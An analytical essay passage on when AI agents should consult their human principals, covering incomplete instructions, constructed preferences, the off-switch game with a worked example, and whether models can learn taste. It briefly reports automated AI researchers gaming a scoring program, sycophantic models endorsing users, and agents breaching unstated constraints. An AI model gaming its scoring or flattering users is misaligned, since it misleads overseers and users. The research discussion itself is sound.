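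Most omissions are less absurd, and an agent can find many of them by asking. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 tasks based on real software jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. The opening request leaves out much of what the client needs. The agent can question a simulated client, played by another model that has the full requirements, until it decides to start. It then builds the software without further help. In a separate run, it answers questions about what the client wanted. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 87.5% on those questions, and 67 of its 100 programs passed every acceptance test.

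Early questions can therefore recover much of what a client knows but hasn't said, though understanding a request doesn't guarantee a working program. But *SWE-Clar* tests only the weaker version of premise 3, because its simulated client has a complete, fixed list of requirements and never has to work out what she wants along the way. In the real conversations behind the tasks, on average 69% of the requirements that clients disclosed after their first request came out in the first quarter of the conversation. The records don't show whether the clients had known the later ones all along.

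An agent also has to notice when its instructions leave something out. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) took 48 tasks and made the goal, context or constraints vague or removed them. It tested five models in four harnesses, over 20,160 runs. When the goal was unclear, the task completion rate fell by 57 percentage points. When the constraints were unclear, completion fell by only 2 points, but the share of runs that respected the constraints fell by 73 points. In one scheduling task, for example, the removed sentence had barred the agent from secret material.

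Nobody answered the agents' questions in these runs, but Huang and colleagues estimated that full answers would have let the agents finish some of the incomplete work without preventing most of the violations. This is probably because an agent stops when it lacks a goal but has no reason to stop and ask about a prohibition it doesn't know exists. A principal may find out only afterwards that an agent opened files she wanted left alone, so it makes sense to count such violations, even though it may seem harsh to mark an agent down for breaking a rule nobody told it.

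Some of the knowledge missing from instructions is specific to the project. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) compares what coding agents worked out before writing code with what they needed to know. The agents most reliably recovered the intent and scope of a request. They did worse on how the existing code is organised and what its data mean, where Codex recovered only about 42% of the expected points. Colleagues rarely explain these things to each other because they already know them.

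This kind of gap only weakly supports premise 3, because a principal can usually say what she already knows if someone asks the right question. It fits Ng's "context advantage", and it should shrink as agents get access to more of a team's documents and learn to ask better questions.

### Cases that nobody foresaw

Economists and lawyers have studied a similar problem in contracts for decades. A complete contract would specify what each side must do in every possible circumstance, but real contracts never do. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, give the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. This seemingly complete contract doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane wipes out the crop or the peas arrive rotten. People can't imagine every circumstance, and writing down those they can imagine would often cost too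 much. Some terms would also be useless because no court could check them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the objectives people give to AI systems are incomplete for similar reasons.

People also leave gaps on purpose. Two parties who expect to know more later may sign a short contract and plan to renegotiate it, which is close to how Steinberger builds software. Adding detail can also make an agreement worse. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, they may neglect creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. A fixed salary may work better. Someone who gives an agent every measurable target she can think of runs the same risk.

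A worker doesn't always have to ask the employer how to fill a gap in the instructions. Suppose someone hires a mover and pays her for each box she carries across a room. If a vase stands in the way, she walks around it, though the contract doesn't mention vases. Law and custom add an implied term that she shouldn't break things. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems need some way to consult the same norms from outside the contract.

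Today's agents are much better placed to do this than the robot, because their training data describes those norms at length. Krentsel and colleagues accept that agents have broad knowledge but doubt that they apply it reliably when the instructions leave it out. The key-value store example supports this doubt, because any engineer would know without being told that the store has to keep data.

Norms also don't settle every case. The boxes might hold medical equipment that patients urgently need, and the same patients might believe that breaking this particular vase would anger the gods and slow their recovery. Similar difficulties arise in business. Krentsel and colleagues imagine an agent that has processed thousands of refunds, all under $100, and then receives a claim for more than $1,000. The manager may realise only then that she wants a person to approve refunds of this size, because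 the question hadn't occurred to her when she wrote the instructions.

For a few narrow tasks, instructions given in advance can settle every decision. An 8-bit adder is a circuit that adds two numbers between 0 and 255 and starts again from 0 when the total passes 255. If its buyer cares only about getting the right sum, one line specifies the correct output for every possible input. If she also cares about power consumption or heat, she needs further requirements, which may have gaps of their own.

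### Preferences that form on seeing the work

In the stronger version of premise 3, part of the standard doesn't exist when the work begins. The Codex team met a similar problem when their agent began to work for half an hour at a time. In Sequoia Capital's interview *OpenAI Codex Team*, the product lead Alexander Embiricos says that users may not know exactly what they want for 30 minutes of work. His colleague Hanson Wang recommends asking the agent for a plan and revising it before the long run starts. A plan helps with decisions that a person can judge from a description, but Ng probably couldn't have chosen his daughter's cat costumes that way. Embiricos also mentions colleagues who run the same task four times and pick the version they like best.

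Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) reviews psychology experiments suggesting that people often form a preference when asked for one, instead of recalling one they already have. In one experiment, he and Sarah Lichtenstein offered gamblers in a Las Vegas casino two bets. The safer bet gave 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and one chance in 12 of losing 24. The long shot gave two chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and ten in 12 of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average, and the gamblers chose each about equally often. But when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they priced the long shot higher about 88% of the time. Even among people who had chosen the safer bet, 87% priced the long shot higher.

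If these gamblers had a fixed ranking of the two bets, they should have ranked them the same way when choosing as when pricing. Slovic explains much of the difference by saying that asking for a price draws people's attention to the size of the prize, while asking for a choice draws it to the chance of winning. Similarly, a principal might prefer one design when an agent shows her two side by side and the other when it asks her to score each out of ten.

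Preferences that people form while making a decision may not last. Simon and colleagues (2008) found that people's preferences shifted as they decided, but the shifts had faded a week later. In a second experiment, they faded within 15 minutes. The shifts seemed to help people make the decision at hand without committing them to the same preferences later.

Expert judgement is also less steady than one might hope. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate seven research ideas related to their own fields, and then another set of seven, typically about three weeks later. In each set, six ideas came from an AI system and one came from a recent paper. The idea from the paper was the same both times, but participants didn't know it would return. They scored each idea for overall quality from 0 to 10 and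 on eight narrower scales, such as originality and clarity, for a total of 7,938 ratings.

When researchers scored the same idea twice, their two scores agreed only moderately. For the idea's overall quality, the intraclass correlation was 0.586, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.348 to 0.759. A value of 1 would mean that everyone gave the same score twice, and a value of 0 would mean that one person's two scores were no closer than the scores of two different people. By the study's estimate, a single researcher's score would have to change by about 4.4 points out of 10 to be confidently taken as a real change of view. On a related measure, agreement was 0.60 for originality and only 0.28 for clarity.

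The word "drifts" in the title overstates this result. The average score for the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points, but the interval around that figure runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so there may have been no general shift. Zhang and colleagues also found no significant change in the weight that participants gave to originality, clarity and the other criteria. The simplest explanation is that participants kept roughly the same criteria but applied them unevenly. The study provides little evidence about why, because each person had only one repeated idea and all the participants came from a single university. It is good evidence that a single judgment is a poor record of a person's standard, but weaker evidence that the standard was still forming.

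Constructed preferences both support and weaken the case for keeping a person involved. A principal can't write down in advance a preference that she forms on the tenth day. But if she would have formed a different one on the eleventh, her answer is less useful to an agent meant to serve her. Steinberger's case is stronger when he learns something lasting from using his product, such as what people do with it, than when he happens to like a joke that day. Slovic draws on work with Robin Gregory and Lichtenstein about how people value the environment to argue that, because questions help form the answer, the people asking them should work like architects building something they can defend rather than archaeologists uncovering what is already there.

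### When an agent gains by asking

So instructions don't cover every decision, at least in open-ended work. Whether the agent should then consult its principal is partly a mathematical question. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies it with what researchers now call an assistance game, in which an agent tries to maximise a person's payoff without knowing exactly what that payoff is.

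The agent is considering an action that is worth U to the principal. It can act at once, which yields U, or do nothing, which yields 0. It can also propose the action and wait while she either allows it or switches the agent off. The agent doesn't know U, but it has beliefs about how likely different values are. A perfectly rational principal does know U and allows the action only if it would not make her worse off. The agent's gain from asking, compared with the better of its other two choices, is

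Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] · Pr(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · Pr(U < 0) }

The first term is the average benefit of a good action multiplied by the probability that the action is good. This is what an agent would lose by giving up without asking. The second term is the average harm of a bad action multiplied by the probability that the action is bad, which is what an agent would risk by going ahead without asking. Neither term can be negative, so asking a perfect reviewer never hurts, and it is strictly better if the agent thinks the action could turn out either way. As the agent becomes certain, one of the probabilities falls to zero, and so does the gain from asking.

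The gain from waiting comes entirely from what her decision reveals about U. If lightning hit the switch at random, waiting could never beat the better of acting and doing nothing. Real people's decisions fall somewhere between random and perfectly rational. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so it would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch.

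To cover such cases, they assume that the principal makes mistakes, but fewer when more is at stake. If the agent's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain becomes

Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here π′ is how steeply her chance of allowing an action rises with its value, and C is the event that she overrules the agent's best guess. The first term grows with the agent's uncertainty and with her ability to tell good actions from bad. The second is the value that would be lost if her interventions were random. When the second term is larger, the agent does better without her. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, because normal distributions and simple patterns of error are seldom realistic.

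### A worked example

Suppose an agent has prepared a change to a login page. The change is worth +10 to the principal with probability p and −8 otherwise, and leaving the page alone is worth 0. Acting without asking is worth 10p − 8(1 − p) on average. A perfect reviewer approves all the good changes and none of the bad ones, so asking her is worth 10p. A reviewer who errs 10% of the time approves 90% of the good changes and 10% of the bad ones, so asking her is worth 9p − 0.8(1 − p). The last column of the table subtracts 1 for each question.

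| Probability that the change is good | Act without asking | Ask a perfect reviewer | Ask a reviewer who errs 10% of the time | Ask the same reviewer at a cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 5.08 | 4.08 |
| 0.80 | 6.4 | 8.0 | 7.04 | 6.04 |
| 0.95 | 9.1 | 9.5 | 8.51 | 7.51 |

At p = 0.6, even the fallible reviewer nearly doubles the value of the work, but at p = 0.95 she lowers it. Out of 100 changes at p = 0.95, 95 are good and five are bad. On average she stops 4.5 of the bad ones, which saves 36 points, but she also blocks 9.5 of the good ones, which loses 95. Her review does more harm than good once p rises above about 0.88. To be worth consulting at 0.95, she would have to err less than about 4% of the time. Below about p = 0.08, the agent should drop the change without asking, because her occasional mistaken approvals would do more harm than her correct ones do good.

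This range narrows considerably if asking reduces the payoff even slightly. If each question reduces it by 1, asking is worthwhile only when p is between about 0.18 and 0.76, and if the reduction is more than about 3.6, asking is never worthwhile. Part of the loss is the principal's time. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which studies clarifying questions in software tasks, adds that too many questions can fill the agent's context with irrelevant answers, which offsets the useful information they bring. When more is at stake, asking is worthwhile over a wider range. If the change were worth +100 or −80, a question that reduced the payoff by 1 would be worthwhile up to about p = 0.87.

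The 10% error rate is an assumption, and real reviewers' error rates vary. If reviewers take more care over important decisions, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume, consulting them about those decisions is worth more than the example suggests. Asking a reviewer who approves everything takes time without improving the decision.

Premise 3 supports asking the reviewer only when the agent's uncertainty outweighs her errors and the burden of consulting her. Incomplete instructions don't justify asking by themselves. An agent may fill the gaps in a request correctly 95 times in 100, and a principal who insisted on filling them herself might end up with a worse product by her own standard.

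This conclusion depends on the agent's estimate of p. If it believes p is 0.95 when it is really 0.6, it goes ahead and earns 2.8 on average, when asking the fallible reviewer would have earned 5.08. *AM-Bench*'s results on missing constraints suggest that this kind of overconfidence is common. An agent can't be unsure about a rule it has never considered, so it may be most confident where it most needs to ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that an agent with too little confidence also produces less value, so making agents doubt everything isn't a solution.

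Training can improve an agent's judgement about when to ask. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent that learned to decide whether to ask based on how valuable the answer would be. It asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions, but across vague and complete instructions, it was right about whether to ask only 84% of the time.

The model also assumes that U has a definite value before the agent asks. That makes sense if the principal has merely left something out, but if she forms her preference by looking at the work, it is harder to say what counts as a reviewer's error. Suppose Ng approved one cat costume today but would have rejected it next month. Either verdict could be the mistake, so the 10% figure would have no clear meaning.

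### Learning from earlier choices

One reply to premise 3 is that an agent with a record of its principal's past choices can infer her preferences and apply them to new work, so it doesn't need complete instructions or constant answers. The off-switch result is consistent with this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that in their model the principal's decision is the only source of information about what she wants. An agent with another source might learn enough to decide alone. In the worked example, learning pushes p towards 0 or 1 until asking is no longer worthwhile.

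Some of the evidence on unstable preferences supports this reply. The inconsistent choices that Slovic describes eventually disappeared in experimental markets where people repeated their decisions, got feedback and paid heavily for inconsistency. The Duke researchers' criteria stayed roughly the same even though their scores varied. If someone applies steady criteria unevenly, an agent that averages over many of her past decisions may match her standard better than her next decision does.

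Zhang and colleagues tried something close to this. After the first round, they adjusted an automatic evaluator to match people's ratings, which greatly improved its predictions on ideas that hadn't been used in the adjustment. They then used it to select the AI-generated ideas for the second round. These scored 0.29 points higher than the first set, but the score of an idea repeated unchanged in both rounds rose by even more. After correcting for the change in each person's ratings, they found no improvement. The difference was −0.16, with an interval from −0.77 to 0.45, which is wide enough to hide a modest gain. The two sets also shared almost half of their ideas on average, which made any improvement harder to detect. Among the ideas that didn't overlap, the corrected gain was 0.12 and still not significant.

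A record of choices may also contain answers that don't express a preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines the ratings developers use to train models to do what people want. Surveys have long shown that people answer questions even when they have no opinion, and raters have to answer too. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from data on harmful content, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of the prompts. Removing any group of raters would change some verdicts, but they report that the inconsistency pushed ratings in a particular direction, which pure noise wouldn't do.

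These raters were judging conversations on difficult moral subjects, whereas a principal who rejects a design for her own product probably means it. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that many judgements reflect real preferences, especially when one answer is clearly better. They suggest checking whether a preference stays the same over time and across different wordings, fits the person's related attitudes, and predicts what the person does. An agent could apply similar checks to its principal's record before relying on it.

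New kinds of cases are a harder problem for the reply. Krentsel and colleagues observe that two models of a person's judgement can match every decision she has made so far and still predict different answers for the next one. Thousands of refunds under $100 fit a policy of approving every honest claim and a policy of approving only honest claims under $500 equally well. More records of small refunds won't show which policy the manager would choose. They recommend that the agent pass the first large claim to a person. They also recommend that it search for such cases before release by constructing examples where plausible readings of the instructions lead to different decisions.

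An agent can often rely on a person's past choices instead of asking about a familiar decision, but much less often when the decision is unfamiliar. Better agents will settle more decisions without asking, since they can draw on the records of many similar businesses and guess what most managers would want. Krentsel and colleagues expect the remaining gaps to be rarer and harder to find. For example, an agent might learn how deletion normally works but still not know whether a deleted file should stay deleted when somebody restores an old backup.

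Learning also becomes circular if the agent influences the choices it learns from. An agent that decides which drafts to show its principal affects what she comes to like. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) warns that satisfied preferences alone can't show whether a system respects people's judgement or has shaped what they want. An agent could predict its principal's choices very well partly because she had grown used to its habits.

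### Missing context and authority

Krentsel and colleagues say a decision may need human judgement either because it depends on context the agent lacks or because it requires authority over what the people concerned want. Context is information, so everything in the worked example applies when the agent lacks it. Once the agent learns why a customer is angry, whether from a manager or from the customer's emails, it no longer has a reason to ask.

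An instruction can leave open a decision that an agent has no authority to make. For example, an instruction to prioritise VIP traffic on a network may mean one thing to the networking team and another to the billing team. Even if an agent could predict perfectly what each team would say, it would still have to favour one of them, and its predictions wouldn't give it the right to do so. Somebody responsible for both teams has to settle the matter, or at least decide who may.

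Research on contracts also treats authority as a separate problem, because someone must have the right to decide cases that a contract doesn't cover. According to the economic results that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield review, the most value is produced when that right goes to whichever side's decisions outside the contract matter more to the joint result. That side can be the agent, and the usual remedy is then to sell the business to the agent, so that it bears the consequences of its own decisions. For an AI system, the equivalent would be to give it the principal's full set of values, which nobody knows how to write down.

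Krentsel and colleagues instead start from the view that only the people concerned, or those who represent them, can define what is acceptable. That is a claim about who is entitled to decide, and the fact that instructions are incomplete doesn't establish it. Someone who accepted premise 3 but cared only about results could let an agent settle the dispute over network traffic if its decisions turned out well.

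Keeping authority with people doesn't require them to review everything. The manager who decides once that the agent may approve refunds up to a certain amount has still made the decision that matters. Krentsel and colleagues recommend that when nobody is available to answer a question, the agent take only steps it can undo, such as work on a separate copy of the system. Anything irreversible or visible to outsiders would wait for approval. An agent that needs an answer about the login page could build both versions overnight, and the principal could look at them in the morning before choosing.

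## What taste is and whether a machine can learn it

Premise 4 is that when quality isn't measured, agents judge it less well than the person whose standard applies. Part of the gap comes from missing context, such as what Ng's daughter likes, which a principal can supply. The rest is taste, and people disagree about whether a machine can learn taste partly because they mean different things by the word.

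### Taste, preference, expertise and verification

Two bad poems show how taste differs from preference, expertise and verification. Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, had two versions of a small language model write a haiku about autumn. One wrote three lines about secrets in the breeze and hues of red and gold. The other started similarly but kept going, repeating a line about "Autumn's autumn leaves" in verse after verse. All three people who compared the poems chose the short one, according to Prolific's *When does an AI metric agree with humans?*

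Verification can't explain their choice. English haiku traditionally have lines of five, seven and five syllables, which a program can count. The short poem has nine syllables in every line. The first three lines of the long one have five, seven and eight, so a program that checked only those lines would rank it higher.

Expertise is knowledge of a field. Someone who has studied Japanese verse could explain that a haiku usually names a season and sets two images side by side, and still be unable to tell a moving haiku from a dull one. A preference only ranks one thing above another, so the three readers may have preferred the winning poem and still thought both were poor. Taste lets a reader notice that the winning poem's last line, "Nature's beauty unfolds, forever", could end almost any poem about nature.

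*The State of HUMAINE*, Prolific's report on a large study of how people compare AI models, distinguishes preference from taste. It defines a preference as a choice that researchers treat as data, and taste as the ability to make good choices. This definition of taste assumes that some choices really are better than others, which philosophers have debated for centuries.

### Hume's trained judges

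In "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757), David Hume tried to reconcile two beliefs that most people hold. One is that there is no arguing about taste, because beauty is a feeling and a feeling can't be false. The other is that some verdicts are plainly wrong. Anyone who judged John Ogilby, a minor poet, equal to Milton would seem as mistaken as someone who thought a molehill was as high as a mountain.

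Hume answers that some people are better judges than others. He retells a story from *Don Quixote* about two men who taste wine from a cask. One finds it good apart from a hint of leather, the other apart from a hint of iron. People laugh at both until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather strap. Hume thinks a good critic likewise notices what is really there in a poem, and that doing so takes good sense, fine perception, practice, wide experience of comparing works, and freedom from prejudice. He takes the standard of taste to be the joint verdict of people with these qualities.

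On this account, taste can in principle be learned, because people acquire much of it through practice and comparison. A language model has processed more writing than any critic could read. Fine perception can also be tested, as it was with the key, by checking whether a judge notices small flaws that others miss. Whether a particular model has taste can then be tested by comparing its verdicts with those of good judges.

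But it is hard to say who the good judges are. Most works contain nothing like the key in Hume's wine barrel, which proved the tasters right. Identifying good critics by the works they admire, and good works by the critics who admire them, is circular. Hume relied partly on the test of time, pointing out that Homer had pleased readers in Athens and Rome and still pleased them in Paris and London. Software designers can't wait that long to learn whether a design is good. Software does offer a check somewhat like the key, though, because a clumsy design often causes trouble when somebody tries to change it.

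### Kant's felt judgement

Immanuel Kant agreed that taste rests on feeling, but he thought people had to judge for themselves. In the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), he writes that someone who enjoys wine from the Canary Islands should say only that it is pleasant to him. But someone who calls a poem beautiful is claiming that other people ought to agree, even though he has no rule that would prove it to them.

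Kant describes a young poet who is sure his poem is beautiful, whatever his friends and the public think. Years later, when practice has sharpened his judgement, he may come to agree with them. If he gave in before then, he would be deferring to them instead of judging for himself. By this standard, a model that perfectly predicted every critic's verdict would still not be exercising taste unless it felt something in response to the work, and its verdicts alone can't show whether it does.

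Premise 4 is about the quality of the verdicts, so it doesn't depend on whether the model enjoys what it judges. Someone who wants a better website needs a model that picks better pages. Kant's view is more relevant to the person who accepts the model's pick without looking, because she hasn't used her own taste, even if she gets a better website.

### Taste as one person's point of view

Hume accepted that two good judges can differ in some of their preferences without either being mistaken. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and we choose favourite authors much as we choose friends. The philosopher Alexander Nehamas, in *Only a Promise of Happiness* (2007), puts such differences at the centre of taste. He thinks that what a person finds beautiful is part of what makes her distinctive, and that a world in which everyone admired the same things would be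 bleak.

If taste is a point of view in this sense, a machine can still learn one. It can imitate Steinberger's jokes, or it may develop habits distinctive enough for people to call a style. But a principal then needs to know whose taste it is as well as how good it is. The costumes in Ng's typing app, for example, had to suit his daughter.

Both accounts describe something real, and how much each applies depends on the work. Almost anyone would say that a button people can't find is badly designed, while a greeting that mentions caffeine and willpower suits some products and owners but not others. Training methods handle cases like the button much better than cases like the greeting.

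### How developers teach a model taste

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that people and models both find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Developers use this when a task has no right answer. *Lecture 8* of the same work gives the example of choosing between two poems.

1. The model writes two answers, A and B, to the same request, and a person picks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these choices.
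2. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to give each answer a score r that predicts the choices. The usual formula is P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))). Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%.
3. They train the first model to write answers that score highly. They normally subtract a penalty that grows as the model's output moves away from what it would have written before this training.

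This is much like Hume's practice and comparison. But Hume wanted the verdicts of a few excellent judges, whereas a reward model often learns from many ordinary ones. A reward model also gives each answer a single score. If half the raters prefer a dry joke and half prefer a warm one, both jokes get the same score, even though every rater thought one was better.

### When the proxy is pushed too far

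A reward model's score is an imperfect proxy for what people think, so a model that searches hard for high-scoring answers will find ones that the reward model overrates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of the person and treated its scores as the truth. They then trained smaller reward models on its choices and optimised answers against those smaller models.

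The smaller model's score kept rising, while the true score rose for a time and then fell. One of their methods was to generate many answers and keep the one with the highest score. The true score then followed approximately

R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the optimised answers have moved from the original model's output, α is how quickly quality improves at first, and β is how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. R peaks at d = α/(2β). At twice that distance, R is back to zero, so the optimisation has produced no net improvement, even though the proxy's score is at its highest yet.

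Flattery is one of the errors that occur with real people. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Users trusted and preferred the flattering models, even though talking to one made them less willing to make up after a quarrel.

The HUMAINE study helps show how large this error is. Each participant talks to two anonymous models about anything they like and then picks a winner. Prolific analysed 49,383 of these votes and found that an answer one standard deviation more flattering than its rival had 1.33 times the odds of winning. After adjusting for each model's overall quality, the figure fell to 1.12. This drop makes more sense if the stronger models were, on average, more flattering. Prolific attributes it to weak models that happen to flatter, but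 weak models lose more often, which would have made the first figure smaller.

Prolific also reports that people have better taste than critics of this kind of training assume. Wins by a more effective answer that was neither longer nor more flattering were 2.49 times as common as wins by a less effective answer that had the help of length or flattery. That is encouraging, but most contests fell into neither group, and another AI model scored how effective the answers were. The share of contests decided by surface appeal has also risen from 6.6% towards 9%. Prolific attributes the rise to models becoming more alike in substance, so that flattery more often breaks the tie.

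Optimisation can exploit an exact measurement as well as a rater's weaknesses. When Anthropic let automated AI researchers submit results to a scoring program as often as they liked, the automated researchers found ways to score well on maths and coding tasks without using the methods under study. Limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was very strict, such as about ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work.

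### Autoresearch with a numerical target

Some loops do well with only a number to aim at. In early 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released a small program called autoresearch, which has three main files. One prepares the data and measures the results, and the agent may not change it. Another trains a small language model, and the agent may change anything in it. The third holds a person's instructions.

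The agent edits the training code, runs it for five minutes and measures how many bits the trained model needs, on average, to encode each byte of text it wasn't trained on. A lower number means better predictions. The agent keeps changes that lower the number and drops the rest. Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, which together made a larger model train 11% faster.

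The agent needed very little taste for this, because the number was close to what Karpathy wanted. The gains also carried over to a larger model, which suggests the agent hadn't merely exploited the test. Karpathy had already used his own judgement when he chose the number and the five-minute limit.

### The same loop with a target that stands for taste

In Prolific's *When does autoresearch need a human?*, Petrova (2026) tried the same method on a task where quality depends on what people like. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 had to find a better way to train a small model with 360 million parameters. The training data was UltraFeedback, a public collection of answer pairs in which GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, had picked the better answer.

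The agent used direct preference optimisation, which trains the model, without a separate reward model, to favour the chosen answer in each pair more than it did before. The target was the share of unseen pairs in which the trained model had shifted towards GPT-4's choice. An untrained model hasn't shifted either way, so it scores 0.500 by definition.

The agent had 50 attempts of about ten minutes each, five of which failed for technical reasons. It adjusted learning rates and variations of the training formula and finished at 0.492, which is worse than no training. One attempt reached 0.508, but the agent couldn't reproduce it. The harness kept or dropped each change after a single run, so the agent probably built on a lucky result. After the tenth attempt, it noted that it should try other kinds of changes, including LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole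 model, but it didn't try LoRA in the remaining 40 attempts.

A researcher then opened a conversation with the same model, gave it the record of the 50 attempts, and asked it to review them and propose something new. Within minutes it suggested LoRA and training only on pairs in which one answer was clearly better. The researcher spent about five minutes on this. On Prolific, 305 people then compared answers from the untrained model and four trained versions, without knowing which was which, and made 1,507 judgements.

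| Version | Where it came from | Score on the target | Wins against the untrained model (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Standard settings | 0.464 | 52.7% (44.2 to 61.0) |
| B | The agent's best result alone | 0.492 | 52.1% (43.2 to 60.8) |
| C | The conversation: LoRA and filtered data | 0.628 | 66.4% (57.6 to 74.2) |
| D | The same, with more added weights | 0.648 | 59.7% (50.9 to 67.9) |

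The conversation clearly helped, but the researcher contributed direction more than taste. The researcher didn't judge which answers were better, and the request was so general that a timer could have sent it every ten attempts. Prolific suggests trying that. It ran the loop only once and didn't test which part of the request helped, so the result doesn't show that the request had to come from a person.

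Taste matters more when people compare the answers. Prolific emphasises that people ranked version C first while the target favoured D, but the evidence is thin. When people compared C and D directly, D won 52.1% of the time, which is too close to show which they preferred. C comes first only in a ranking that combines all the pairings. Prolific also reports a rank correlation of 0.80 between the target and people's preferences, but with only four versions, a random order would match at least that closely one time in six.

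The results differed by type of prompt. On requests for personal advice, people favoured the lower-scoring version in only 29% of comparisons. On prompts that called for the right emotional tone, such as a message to someone going through a breakup, they favoured it in 24 out of 40, or 60%. With so few comparisons, the 60% could be due to chance, but even then the target would be no use for judging tone, because it would predict people's preferences no better than a coin toss.

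Prolific attributes the disagreements to GPT-4's bias toward long, heavily structured and cautious answers. The participants' comments only partly support this. One complained of a "corporate AI feel", but across the study, detail (181 comments) and clear formatting (155) were each praised more often than brevity (116). Some failures also had little to do with taste. Version D, which wrote the endless haiku, told a child that the molecules in ice speed up until they reach the speed of sound.

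A developer could replace GPT-4's old judgments with those of current users. Kaon Labs, which runs an entertainment platform with millions of daily users, describes an autoresearch loop that does this by showing people two answers and feeding their choices back to the agent. GPT-4 then no longer stands in for the people the model serves, but the agent gains a direct incentive to flatter them.

### Whether a maintainer would accept the code

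A practical test of taste in programming is whether a project's maintainer would merge a change, or accept it into the code. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, studied changes written by AI agents that had passed the automatic tests in a popular benchmark. Maintainers would have rejected about half of them, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to respond to feedback.

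The company Cognition built a benchmark around this gap. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing FrontierCode* that more than 20 maintainers of well-known open-source projects wrote the tasks and grading criteria, spending over 40 hours on each task. Some criteria are blockers, meaning the maintainer would refuse a change that failed one. A solution that fails a blocker scores zero, and any other solution earns a weighted share of the points for qualities such as readability.

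One task is to write a single function that prints every warning in a program. Some warnings run over several lines, and the maintainer wanted the whole message to go through the new function. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through it and printed the rest directly. Users would see the same text either way, but if somebody later changed the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line would go there and the rest would still appear on the screen.

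This flaw is like the key in Hume's cask, because a later change would reveal it to everyone. The maintainer noticed it in advance and wrote it down as a criterion that a grader could check automatically. Lu and colleagues prefer to have a language model grade soft qualities such as readability. Once a person has put a judgment of taste into words, a machine can often apply it, and software teams now use written rules this way in their own projects.

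Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks than the previous version, 1.1, and puts more weight on unstated requirements. For example, an agent that fixes a bug in one place should look for the same bug in similar code. Models that had similar scores on 1.1 scored further apart on 2.0. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% to 45.5%, while the Chinese model Kimi K3 fell from 44.2% to 17.7%.

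In November, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reported a new best score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 41.1%, though Carbon ran at a lower effort setting. Fable did slightly worse at its maximum effort setting than at the one below, so too little thinking time doesn't fully explain its remaining mistakes.

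At least 49.1% of Fable's solutions must have cleared every blocker, and probably more did, because solutions that fail a blocker get nothing and the rest get at most full marks. So a score of 49.1% doesn't mean that maintainers would reject the other half. Cognition gives no score for skilled human programmers who don't know the project. In 80% of the tasks, the benchmark's reference solution differs from the change that the project originally accepted, which suggests that the benchmark's standard is stricter than everyday practice.

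The Context's *FrontierCode* (2026), a commentary on the benchmark's first version, argues that the careful review process makes subjective judgement more consistent without making it objective. The maintainers and Cognition's researchers still decide what good code is. That subjectivity is less of a problem for premise 4, because the premise compares agents with the people who set the standard. The benchmark is good evidence that agents still often miss a maintainer's standard when they write code, but it doesn't test whether they would recognise the better of two finished changes.

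### Sameness in what models write

Language models can write very similar things, which is easy to miss when judges look at one piece at a time. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time and collected 50 answers from each. Most of the 1,250 answers compared time to either a river or a weaver, even though different companies had made the models and the settings allowed for plenty of randomness.

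A reader who saw just one of these metaphors might think it good, but someone with the wide experience of comparison that Hume describes would recognise it as the usual one. Training on preferences may be partly responsible, because training a model to get the highest score pushes it towards its safest answer. *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) adds that raters tend to prefer familiar text, so the reward itself favours typical writing.

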